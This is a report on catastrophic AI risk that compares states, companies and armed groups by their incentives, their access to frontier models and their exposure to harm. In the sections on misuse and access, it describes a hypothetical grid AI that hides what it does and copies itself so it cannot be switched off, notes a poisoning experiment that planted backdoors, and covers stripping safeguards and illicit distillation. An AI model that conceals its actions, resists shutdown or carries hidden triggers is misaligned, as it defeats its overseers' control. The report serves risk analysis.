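# Catastrophic AI risk from states, technology companies and armed groups

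## Catastrophe, existential risk and the three kinds of actor

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence will help cause harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the breakdown of whole societies. The concern is mostly about general-purpose AI, meaning programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of data and can then write text, produce software, answer scientific questions or operate a computer for someone. AI has not yet caused a disaster on that scale. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both raised the worry in the early days of computing, and legislatures as well as philosophers now discuss it. States, companies and armed groups could all cause such a disaster or make it more likely. They differ in their aims, in the AI they can obtain, and in how much they would lose in a catastrophe.

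### How bad is catastrophic?

Definitions of catastrophe differ widely in the minimum level of harm they require. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets it at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the word only for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, about 800 million people, and from which humanity can still recover.

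Lawmakers have set a much lower threshold. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which regulates developers of the most capable models, a risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The AI must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaped its developer's control. This threshold suits a law meant to make companies report trouble early, but it is less suited to comparing world-scale dangers, because a $2 billion theft by an unsupervised AI program would meet it. The standard of millions of deaths, close to Chin's, is more useful for that comparison.

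Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which includes anything that would end intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. The US Code defines the term more narrowly, as extinction only. The difference matters especially for states. A world dictatorship that used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but not under the American one, because humanity would survive.

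Ordinary harm from AI is already common. A typical case is a hiring program that marks down qualified applicants because of their sex. Grey and Segerie cite a public database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI caused harm or nearly did. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), using OECD records gathered up to August 2026, also reports harms to rights, physical safety and economic assets. A catastrophe would be something like an engineered pandemic as deadly as the influenza of 1918, which killed 50 to 100 million people. A permanent dictatorship, or an engineered disease that left no survivors, would be an existential catastrophe.

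The two upper levels differ in whether humanity can recover, which the number of dead does not reliably indicate. Bostrom classed even a world war with conventional weapons as "endurable" because humanity could eventually rebuild, though he added that this made it neither acceptable nor minor. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) draw a similar line between events that set civilisation back and events that end it, in a report by the research institute RAND that followed a 2022 Act of Congress on the subject. Some researchers would spend heavily on preventing even improbable existential catastrophes, because survivors could not work out what went wrong and build better defences, as they could after a lesser catastrophe.

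### One blow or many

Most writing on existential risk from AI describes a single overwhelming event. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) is given the goal of making paperclips. It kills humans so that they cannot switch it off, then turns everything within reach into paperclips. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this kind of risk decisive and distinguishes it from an accumulative kind, in which many smaller harms weaken a society's ability to absorb shocks until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes irreversible collapse. She compares the accumulative kind to climate change, where no single emission does much damage.

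Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has destroyed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, a few technology firms control the strongest AI, governments use it to watch their citizens, and forged media have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack networked household devices and combine them into tools for attacking infrastructure. Society still functions, though badly, until an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no one trusts any more fail to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

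A decisive catastrophe has one source, an AI system with access to almost everything, and each gain in its power makes the next gain easier. In an accumulative catastrophe, many unremarkable AI systems each disturb one part of society, and the disturbances make one another worse. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.

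Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than Rome or the Maya cities were, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This reply is only half convincing. The pandemic showed that a shock can spread fast and far, but economies and supply chains recovered, and in an existential catastrophe they never would. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker reading, in which harms accumulate into a catastrophe that is not existential, and this is considerably easier to defend.

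A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), points out that gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while human control declines. This is a real weakness in the 2040 story, where the electricity, capital and supply chains that advanced AI needs are failing. There is also little evidence for the build-up itself. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) extends the idea to everyday conversations with chatbots, whose influence might compound over months of use, but it presents this scenario as an illustration, not as proof.

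Even so, the distinction changes who deserves attention. If the danger is decisive, the conduct of the few organisations able to build the most powerful systems matters most, but if it is accumulative, criminal gangs and mid-sized governments inclined towards surveillance contribute too. California's statute counts only harm from a single incident, so it does not cover slow accumulation.

### Three kinds of actor, four questions

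In this report, a state is a recognised government and its armed forces, intelligence services and ministries. A company is a business whose owners and managers decide what it builds and sells. Google and Amazon, for example, develop AI models and rent out computers that others use to develop theirs. A non-state armed group is an organised group that uses force and is not under a recognised government's authority.

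Four questions apply to each kind of actor. What does it believe it would gain or lose by a course of action (its incentive)? What AI can it use, alter, copy or build (its access)? How could it contribute to a catastrophe, whether on purpose or not? What could it lose if the catastrophe happened (its exposure)?

An actor's intentions, its means and its exposure to the damage can suggest different levels of risk. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, wanted to bring about the end of the world. It was far from having the means to do so, but the prospect of being destroyed too did not deter it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) reports that the attack killed 13 people and injured 5,800. A large technology company is nearly the opposite, with extraordinary means, no wish for a disaster, and a great deal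 of property that a disaster would ruin.

Many organisations do not fit clearly into one of the three kinds. The most useful test is who gives the orders and who can overrule them.

A state-owned company, such as a national telecoms operator that trains its own AI models, may operate for profit from day to day, and in those decisions it behaves as a company. But the government appoints its leadership and can direct it to hand a model to the army, so any assessment of the AI a state can use should include the company's models.

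The Houthis are harder to classify. They seized Yemen's capital, Sanaa, in 2014, and they collect taxes, run courts and govern much of the country's population. The United Nations recognises a rival government, so by definition they remain a non-state armed group. But their exposure is more like a state's because, unlike a cell with no fixed address, they have territory and revenue that an enemy can threaten.

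State-backed hacking groups are hard to classify, mostly because outsiders often cannot tell them from criminal gangs that a government merely tolerates. If a group's members work for an intelligence service, or under contract to one, their attacks are acts of the state. No official commands a gang that is merely tolerated, so its attacks are not acts of the state. Such a gang counts as an armed group only if it uses force, for instance by attacking a hospital's systems in a way that endangers patients. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, finds that both criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

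Hendrycks and colleagues mention "simply disturbed individuals" alongside Aum Shinrikyo and ISIS as possible users of biological weapons, because AI might supply some of the expertise for which an attacker once needed other people. It makes sense to treat a lone attacker as the limiting case of an armed group, with the same route to harm but no organisation for police to infiltrate and no leader to negotiate with.

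A company that runs military systems, such as the software an army uses to select targets, is still classed as a company because its managers chose the contract and can decline to renew it. The state decides whether to strike. If the software misidentifies a target, both may be responsible, but the law can treat them quite differently. California's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, expressly excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

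### How a frontier model is made and reached

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. California's statute instead defines it as a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers begin by collecting and cleaning an immense quantity of text, images and other data, much of it from the internet. The model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that records its strength.

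In the main stage of training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples. Whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make later attempts slightly better. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which sit in data centres, large buildings full of networked computers. The chips and their running time are usually called compute. Developers then refine the model in a second stage, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. As safeguards, they also train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check its inputs and outputs.

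Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished model is a set of easily copied numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model without its developer.

Developers therefore choose how much access to give. They can keep a model entirely to themselves, offer it through a website or app, or sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests over the internet. A model offered through a website, app or API is hosted, meaning that it stays on computers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for suspicious requests, repair a faulty safeguard or close an account. Some developers also let customers adjust a hosted model with further training, without giving them the weights.

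An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Small firms, universities and speakers of neglected languages gain a lot from such models because they can adapt them without paying for the original training. But a hostile user can also remove the safeguards with a modest amount of retraining on a private machine, where no developer is watching, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A model's abilities can also spread without the developer's consent. A thief could take the weights of a closed model, or a customer could copy some of its abilities by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

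### Misuse, accident and loss of control

A power cut can illustrate three ways in which AI might do harm. Misuse is harm that a person or organisation intends and uses AI to bring about, as when saboteurs use a model to write malicious code that shuts down a city's electricity. An accident is harm that nobody intended and that people can still stop, as when an AI system balancing the grid misreads a sensor and cuts supply, but engineers can take over and restore power. Loss of control would occur if the system kept cutting supply against its operators' wishes, hid what it was doing, and had copied itself to other machines so that switching it off no longer worked.

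Accidents can happen without advanced AI or bad intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to the Chernobyl and space shuttle Challenger disasters, where organisations mismanaged complex technology. Loss of control requires much more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about whether all three will ever coincide. Some think human extinction is a plausible result, while others expect that AI will never acquire the abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report also describes a passive form of loss of control, similar to Kasirzadeh's accumulative path, in which people hand so many decisions to AI that they gradually lose control without any system resisting them.

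One disaster can combine several of these. If a company guards its model weights carelessly and they leak, the leak is an accident, but an armed group that then uses the weights to build a weapon is misusing them. Hendrycks and colleagues also consider people who might deliberately release an uncontrolled AI agent, a system that pursues goals with little supervision. The release would be misuse, but if the agent spread beyond anyone's reach, even the person who released it could not stop it.

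## Sorting the dangers by who causes them

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort society-wide harms from AI by who is accountable, whereas categories such as misuse, accident and loss of control describe what goes wrong. They consider whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a single group, and whether they acted deliberately. They borrowed their method, the fault tree, from safety engineering. Engineers start from a disaster they want to avoid and divide its possible causes with yes-or-no questions until every case is covered.

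### A tree of five questions

The tree starts from an AI technology that has harmed a whole society. At each question, "no" settles the classification and "yes" leads to the next question.

| Question | Outcome if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Did one identifiable group create the technology? | Diffuse responsibility | Trading programs from many firms interact and crash the stock market |
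| Did the creators expect a major effect on society? | Bigger than expected | Hate speech that a company generated to test its filters leaks onto the internet |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected | A popular email assistant gradually makes its users distrust one another |
| Did they intend harm? | Wilful indifference | A firm keeps a profitable system running after its staff warn that it hurts users |
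| Were they acting for a state? | Criminal weaponisation | Criminals make delivery drones carry explosives |

Five answers of "yes" lead to state weaponisation, such as a government's use of armed drones for mass killing.

The stock market example comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when many companies' trading programs reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off American shares in minutes. People were able to step in and reverse the damage.

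Critch and Russell also tell a fictional story, the Production Web, in which competing firms sell software that advises managers. It works so well that managers let it run their staff, and companies that insist on keeping human workers lose to cheaper and faster rivals. At first, life improves in almost every country. Then automated companies in construction, freight, materials and manufacturing begin trading mostly with each other, until they need nothing from outside. Auditors cannot follow what they are doing. By the time everyone agrees that these companies no longer serve people, people depend on them for basic needs and no one can stop them. The companies go on using up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

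The early steps are believable because they need only ordinary competition, but the ending is harder to accept. Governments can still send soldiers to close a refinery even though, as Critch and Russell point out, they have struggled to restrain the oil industry.

The tree is of limited help in comparing states, companies and armed groups, because only its last question concerns the kind of actor. A company or a ministry could fall under any of the first four outcomes. The tree also classifies harm by the intentions of the AI's creators, who may not be the people who use it to do harm. Even the delivery drones fit badly, because the programmers who wrote the original software only wanted to deliver parcels.

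### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom starts from technologies and asks what would make them ruinous. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at governing itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, today more than a billion people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

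Bostrom blames three features of the present world. Police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime. No authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom calls these people the apocalyptic residual. He thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide, though this is a guess.

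In a **Type-1** vulnerability, destruction is so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause devastation. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. One bomber could not end civilisation, but hundreds might each destroy a city. The easier an attack is, the less destructive it needs to be to cause devastation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a germ that kills billions in that time, a single success would be enough.

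Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would lower Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. The effect is small because no one knows how powerful a future weapon would be, so devastation might take one attacker or thousands. Halving the number of would-be destroyers prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. If the number needed is equally likely to fall within each power of ten, the chance of this is about 10% when the uncertainty covers three powers of ten, and about 5% when it covers six.

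A **Type-2a** vulnerability exists when a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. During the Cold War, both superpowers could hide nuclear missiles in submarines and retaliate after an attack, so neither gained much by striking first. If the submarines had been easy to track, the side that struck first might have escaped retaliation, and fear alone could have started a war.

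In a **Type-2b** vulnerability, many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom's example is a hypothetical in which global warming raises temperatures by 15 or 20°C. The actors don't need unusual motives. He suspects that saving less than 1% of annual income could tempt half of humanity into a habit whose combined effect was ruinous.

A **Type-0** vulnerability is a hidden danger that surprises people who took ordinary care. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of about 6 megatons of TNT. The bomb released 15 megatons because one form of lithium, which they had assumed would not contribute to the explosion, made it larger. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists had calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right. A disaster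 counts as Type-0 only if the people involved would have gone ahead even without rivals to worry about.

Bostrom does not claim to know whether the urn contains a black ball. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier, and warns against relying too much on governance. The warning matters because Bostrom's remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities is surveillance close enough to catch anyone who begins preparing an attack. Bostrom acknowledges that the same surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion.

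### Do the types match the actors?

Matching Type-1 to armed groups, Type-2a to states and Type-2b to companies works for the clearest cases, but each pairing has exceptions. Aum Shinrikyo, which sought both nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them, fits the first pairing, and the Cold War superpowers fit the second.

An armed group that hopes to govern a country has little reason to destroy it, so most such groups probably don't belong to the apocalyptic residual, Bostrom's term for people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Lone individuals may belong to it, including some who work for governments. Bostrom notes that many people besides a state's leader can have access to its nuclear weapons. At one point during the coup of August 1991, plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

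Type-2a includes any actor with enough power. Bostrom says these will typically be states, "perhaps alongside a few especially powerful non-state actors". His AI example is a race to build superintelligence, in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or lose its lead to someone more reckless. The leading developer could easily be a company.

Companies such as Google and Amazon fit Type-2b worst of all, because it requires many actors who each matter very little, like drivers or people who cut down a few trees. Ordinary businesses that hand decisions to AI because their competitors have done so, as in the Production Web, fit much better. States can also contribute to a Type-2b disaster, for instance by leaving others to pay for cutting emissions.

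One of Bostrom's cases blurs the distinction between his types. He imagines rulers who each kill much of their own population once robots can replace workers and an AI police force can put down any revolt. He treats this as a special case of Type-2a, although no single ruler would need to kill enough people to devastate civilisation.

The types are more useful as a guide to prevention. Persuading 99% of potential attackers to give up may achieve little against a Type-1 danger, because the remaining 1% could still cause a catastrophe. In a Type-2a confrontation between two superpowers, changing the attitudes of two governments could remove most of the danger.

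### Four causes

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic risks by four causes, so they do not need to match each danger to one kind of actor. Malicious use is the intentional cause. An AI race is a structural cause, in which competition pushes companies or countries to take risks that none of them wants. Organisational risks are accidents within the institutions that build and run AI. Rogue AI covers loss of control, and its cause is internal to the technology.

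A government could be responsible for harm from all four. It could use AI surveillance to make its rule permanent, or deploy unreliable autonomous weapons for fear that a rival will do so first. It could have an accident, as a Soviet military laboratory did in 1979 when it released anthrax spores in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. It could also lose control of an AI system it had built.

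Companies have already had minor accidents of this kind. Researchers at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, once reversed the sign of a training reward by mistake, so a system meant to write uplifting text was rewarded for the opposite. It learned overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit writing.

Rogue AI is a separate category here, while Critch and Russell's tree treats it as something the creators either failed to foresee or chose to risk. But this classification is less precise about who is responsible, since malicious use includes both a lone poisoner and a totalitarian government.

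### One stolen model, three classifications

Suppose a company trains a frontier model that can help design dangerous viruses. A foreign state's hackers copy the weights, and the state gives them to a militia it supports. The militia removes the safeguards and uses the model to develop a virus that kills millions of people.

In Critch and Russell's tree, the company is the creator and certainly expected its model to have a major effect on society. The result is "worse than expected" if its managers did not foresee a serious danger, and wilful indifference if they foresaw it and carried on. The classification stops before it reaches the thieves or the killers. The militia could be counted as a creator because it altered the model, which would make this criminal weaponisation. If the state did the altering, it could be counted as a creator instead, which would make this state weaponisation.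 The same deaths can therefore have four different labels, depending on who counts as a creator.

Bostrom's types describe the condition of the world, so a single attack does not show which type applies. The world would have a Type-1 vulnerability if the model made mass killing easy for anyone who held the weights and some holders were willing to bring disaster on themselves as well. The state's part looks more like Type-2a, because governments steal rivals' technology and arm allies for ordinary reasons, and here those reasons would lead to devastation. Killing millions would still fall well short of Bostrom's threshold of 15% of humanity.

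Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme handles this example best because its causes can follow one another. They describe a similar sequence in which competition leads a company to spend less on security, its model leaks, and someone with hostile aims obtains it. In the stolen-model case, the race led to the weak security, an organisational failure allowed the theft, and the militia's attack is malicious use. Rogue AI is involved only if the model also escapes the militia's control.

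Chin rates each danger on seven dimensions instead of sorting dangers into categories. The dimensions include intent, the number of agents involved and whether the harm spreads to outsiders. The ratings can still oversimplify. Chin rates the misuse of AI for biological and similar weapons as the work of a single agent, with harm mostly confined to those directly involved. But the stolen model passes through three organisations, and nearly all of the dead would be outsiders.

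### Culprits and incentives

A list of who caused each danger can be correct and still leave out why they acted. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that people who divide AI risks into misuse and accidents tend to focus on the last step before the harm. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

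Their best example is a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake. They worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

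Other dangers may have no culprit. If AI helped states find one another's hidden nuclear missiles, each state would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if every AI system worked as intended and no one misused it.

This objection is strongest against the category of wilful indifference, which groups a company that ignores a known danger because its more careful rivals are going bankrupt with one that is merely greedy. Punishing the first company's managers would achieve little if another firm then took its place. The objection is weaker against diffuse responsibility, Bostrom's Type-2 vulnerabilities and the AI race, which already take the surrounding incentives into account.

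*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online essay written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, replies that structure is a way of looking at any risk, and that a risk can have structural causes and also be an accident or a case of misuse. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of existential risk is structural. A better question is how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk.

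The reply is convincing for most cases, since incentives usually cause harm by influencing somebody's decisions. Uber's engineers were under pressure, but they could have left the brake on. A comment below the essay borrows a finer scale of blame from law, which distinguishes between harm that people intend, accept as a known side effect, knowingly risk, should have foreseen, or could not have foreseen. By this standard, the company in the stolen-model example was reckless if its managers knew that thieves could probably take the weights, and negligent if they never checked. Competition might explain why they saved money on security, but it would not excuse them. It would also be a reason to impose the same security rules on every developer, so that careful companies did not lose business to competitors that spent less on security.

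## Access: who can use, build or steal advanced AI

In the stolen-model example, the militia could do far more with the weights than as a paying customer, whose account the company could close. The table lists six levels of access, roughly from easiest to hardest to obtain.

| Level of access | Who can reach it | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Paid use under safeguards | Nearly anyone with a payment card, including people who hide who they are | Expert help, until the developer notices and objects |
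| Downloaded weights | Anyone who can buy or rent enough chips | Private use with the safeguards removed |
| Distillation | Companies that already train models | A private model with some of a closed model's abilities |
| Stolen weights | Mainly states with strong intelligence services, and dishonest employees | Private use of the closed model itself |
| Compute to train a frontier model | A small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese | Abilities that no earlier model had |
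| Unreleased internal models | The developer's staff and a few outside testers | Use of new abilities before rivals or defenders have them |

Some actors skip levels of access. For example, an intelligence service that has never trained a frontier model could steal one, but it might still lack the compute to build the next model.

### Renting a model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bars customers in China, Russia and Iran and can require suspicious users to prove their identity, but some people get around these barriers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes resellers who open thousands of accounts with false names and stolen payment cards, then sell access to people in countries where Claude is unavailable. In another case, criminals stole an access key from a victim's software supplier and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

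According to Anthropic, the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work, so these customers used Claude without knowing it. One of them, who Anthropic thinks probably had links to the Chinese army, was analysing footage from hundreds of cameras to see whether one person was behaving abnormally.

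Even so, Anthropic could close the accounts it caught misusing its models. Apart from one case of copying, it found no misuse of its two strongest model families, Fable and Mythos. But Anthropic is reporting on its own products, and it can count only the misuse it detects.

### Downloading the weights

Moonshot began selling access to its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It published them on time, and after that neither Moonshot nor anyone else could switch the model off.

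*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models trail the best closed models available to the public. For each open-weight model, Raschka found when a closed model had first matched its score on a combined index of tests. When Kimi's weights were released, it matched a version of Claude released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared since. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

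Three months is at the short end of the estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's abilities and the resources behind them, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a wider gap in hacking, based on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 sets of tests and reports a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are, perhaps because the questions end up in training data.

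A model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai). Software makers often publish a security fix before it reaches their users, and attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. GLM 5.3 used such fixes to attack six recent versions of Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users. Without human help, it built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer, for about $1,000 per version. The researchers ran the test offline and could not repeat the result with Chrome.

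Withholding a closed model delays wider access to its capabilities only for a limited time. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the two models' hacking ability on three simulated computer networks. Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026, from the general public. Five months later, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had about the same hacking ability on those tests. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

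### What a three-month lag means

The faster AI improves, the larger the gap in ability that a given lag represents. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measure the speed of improvement with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models reach up to 27 hours.

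If open-weight models improve at the same rate as closed ones and lag by L months, the closed models' time horizon is 2^(L/3.6) times as long. That is about 1.8 times for a lag of three months and 3.9 times for seven months, the upper end of the estimates for hacking. When the best closed model can manage a 27-hour task, an open-weight model three months behind can manage a task of about 15 hours, and one seven months behind about 7 hours. This assumes that a lag on a general index or a hacking test is the same as a lag in time horizon, which may not be true of every skill.

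If the lag stays constant, the ratio between the two horizons stays the same while the difference in hours grows. After another year at this pace, the best closed model would reach about 270 hours and an open-weight model three months behind would reach about 150. Open-weight models would still gain any particular ability three months after the best closed models. If an attack required a model with a horizon of 100 hours, the best closed models would get there in about seven months and open-weight models in about ten. After that, anyone able to run the weights could attempt the attack, however far ahead the best closed models were by then. AI Safety Fundamentals, a teaching programme on AI risk, points out that a harmful decision by just one of them may be enough for a catastrophe.

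The lag between the best closed models and open ones still gives defenders some time. Software companies can use the closed models to find and repair flaws before most attackers have equally good tools. Three months may be enough to repair a browser, but it is very little time to develop a vaccine and distribute it worldwide. The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish the weights of their best models, which they could decide to stop doing or governments could prohibit.

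### One copy or thousands

Running many copies of an open-weight model takes a lot of compute. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights. If each parameter takes up half a byte, a common level of compression, the model fills 1.4 terabytes. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a group would need at least 18 of them to run one copy. A company with 100,000 could run more than 5,000 copies and give each a different part of a problem.

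Scarce compute limits some dangers more than others. Searching millions of computers for weaknesses, or arguing with millions of voters at once, takes a great deal of compute. But one copy of an AI model, given enough time, may be enough to produce a working weapon design or find a way into a power company's network.

### Copying and stealing closed models

Distillation trains one model on another's answers. Developers often use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when a company secretly distills someone else's model on an industrial scale and without permission.

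In its September 2026 report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of illicit distillation. Operators linked to Alibaba ran the largest campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, the campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to generate nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic attributes another 23 million exchanges in the same months to Moonshot.

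The original model's safeguards do not carry over to a distilled copy. Anthropic's experiments suggest that such a copy can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the answers it was trained on contain little about either subject, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything.

A careful developer cannot stop an ability from spreading on its own. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable but gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its employees judged their safeguards to be weaker.

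People disagree about how much of China's progress comes from copying. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, and outsiders cannot check its counts. Moonshot has said that Kimi K3 improved because of its own new architecture. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, adds that K3.1 Pro was better still, even though American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and could have trained it on answers collected between May and July.

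*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, provides the usual way of assessing the danger of stolen weights. It divides attackers into five levels by the resources behind an operation. At the lowest level, an amateur works alone for a few days and spends up to $1,000. The middle level covers criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders, with the equivalent of about ten skilled people, several months and up to $1 million. At the highest level, one of the world's most capable states assigns a thousand experts for years and spends up to $1 billion. The report also defines five matching security levels, each of which would probably stop the corresponding kind of attacker.

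Progress since then has been partial. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced security measures meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not the most sophisticated state operations. They included limits on how fast data can leave its systems, so that copying the large file of model weights would take long enough for someone to notice. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) still describes the implementation of RAND's framework as incomplete. A major intelligence service could therefore plausibly steal a frontier model, while most armed groups would need a leak, a bribed employee or a friendly government.

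Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned about attackers who alter a model than about those who copy it. An attacker who gets documents into the training data may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. This can take little access, because developers gather much of their data from the public internet. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. They think a model that secretly and persistently worked for a foreign government would be much more dangerous, but that current models lack the abilities this would require.

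### Who owns the chips

Few organisations have enough compute to train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates companies' chip holdings at the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that could do the same amount of calculation. Google's holding implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, and the other companies' shares in the table are based on that total.

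| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | About 25% |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | About 17% |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | About 12% |
| Meta | About 2.25 million | About 11% |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | About 5% |
| All Chinese companies together | About 1 million | Just over 5% |

Epoch AI bases these estimates on company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage, so small differences mean little. The estimates still show clear concentration, with the five American companies' combined share rising from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

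The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, with Anthropic relying mainly on Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that Google rents much of its stock to others or needs it for other products, so its own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use that share. Amazon and Google therefore influence frontier AI through the chips they rent to competitors as well as the models they develop. No government appears in the table, and a state's access to computing power on this scale depends largely on the companies it can buy from or command.

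Epoch AI has also used customs records to estimate where chips end up, regardless of who owns them. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are less powerful models.

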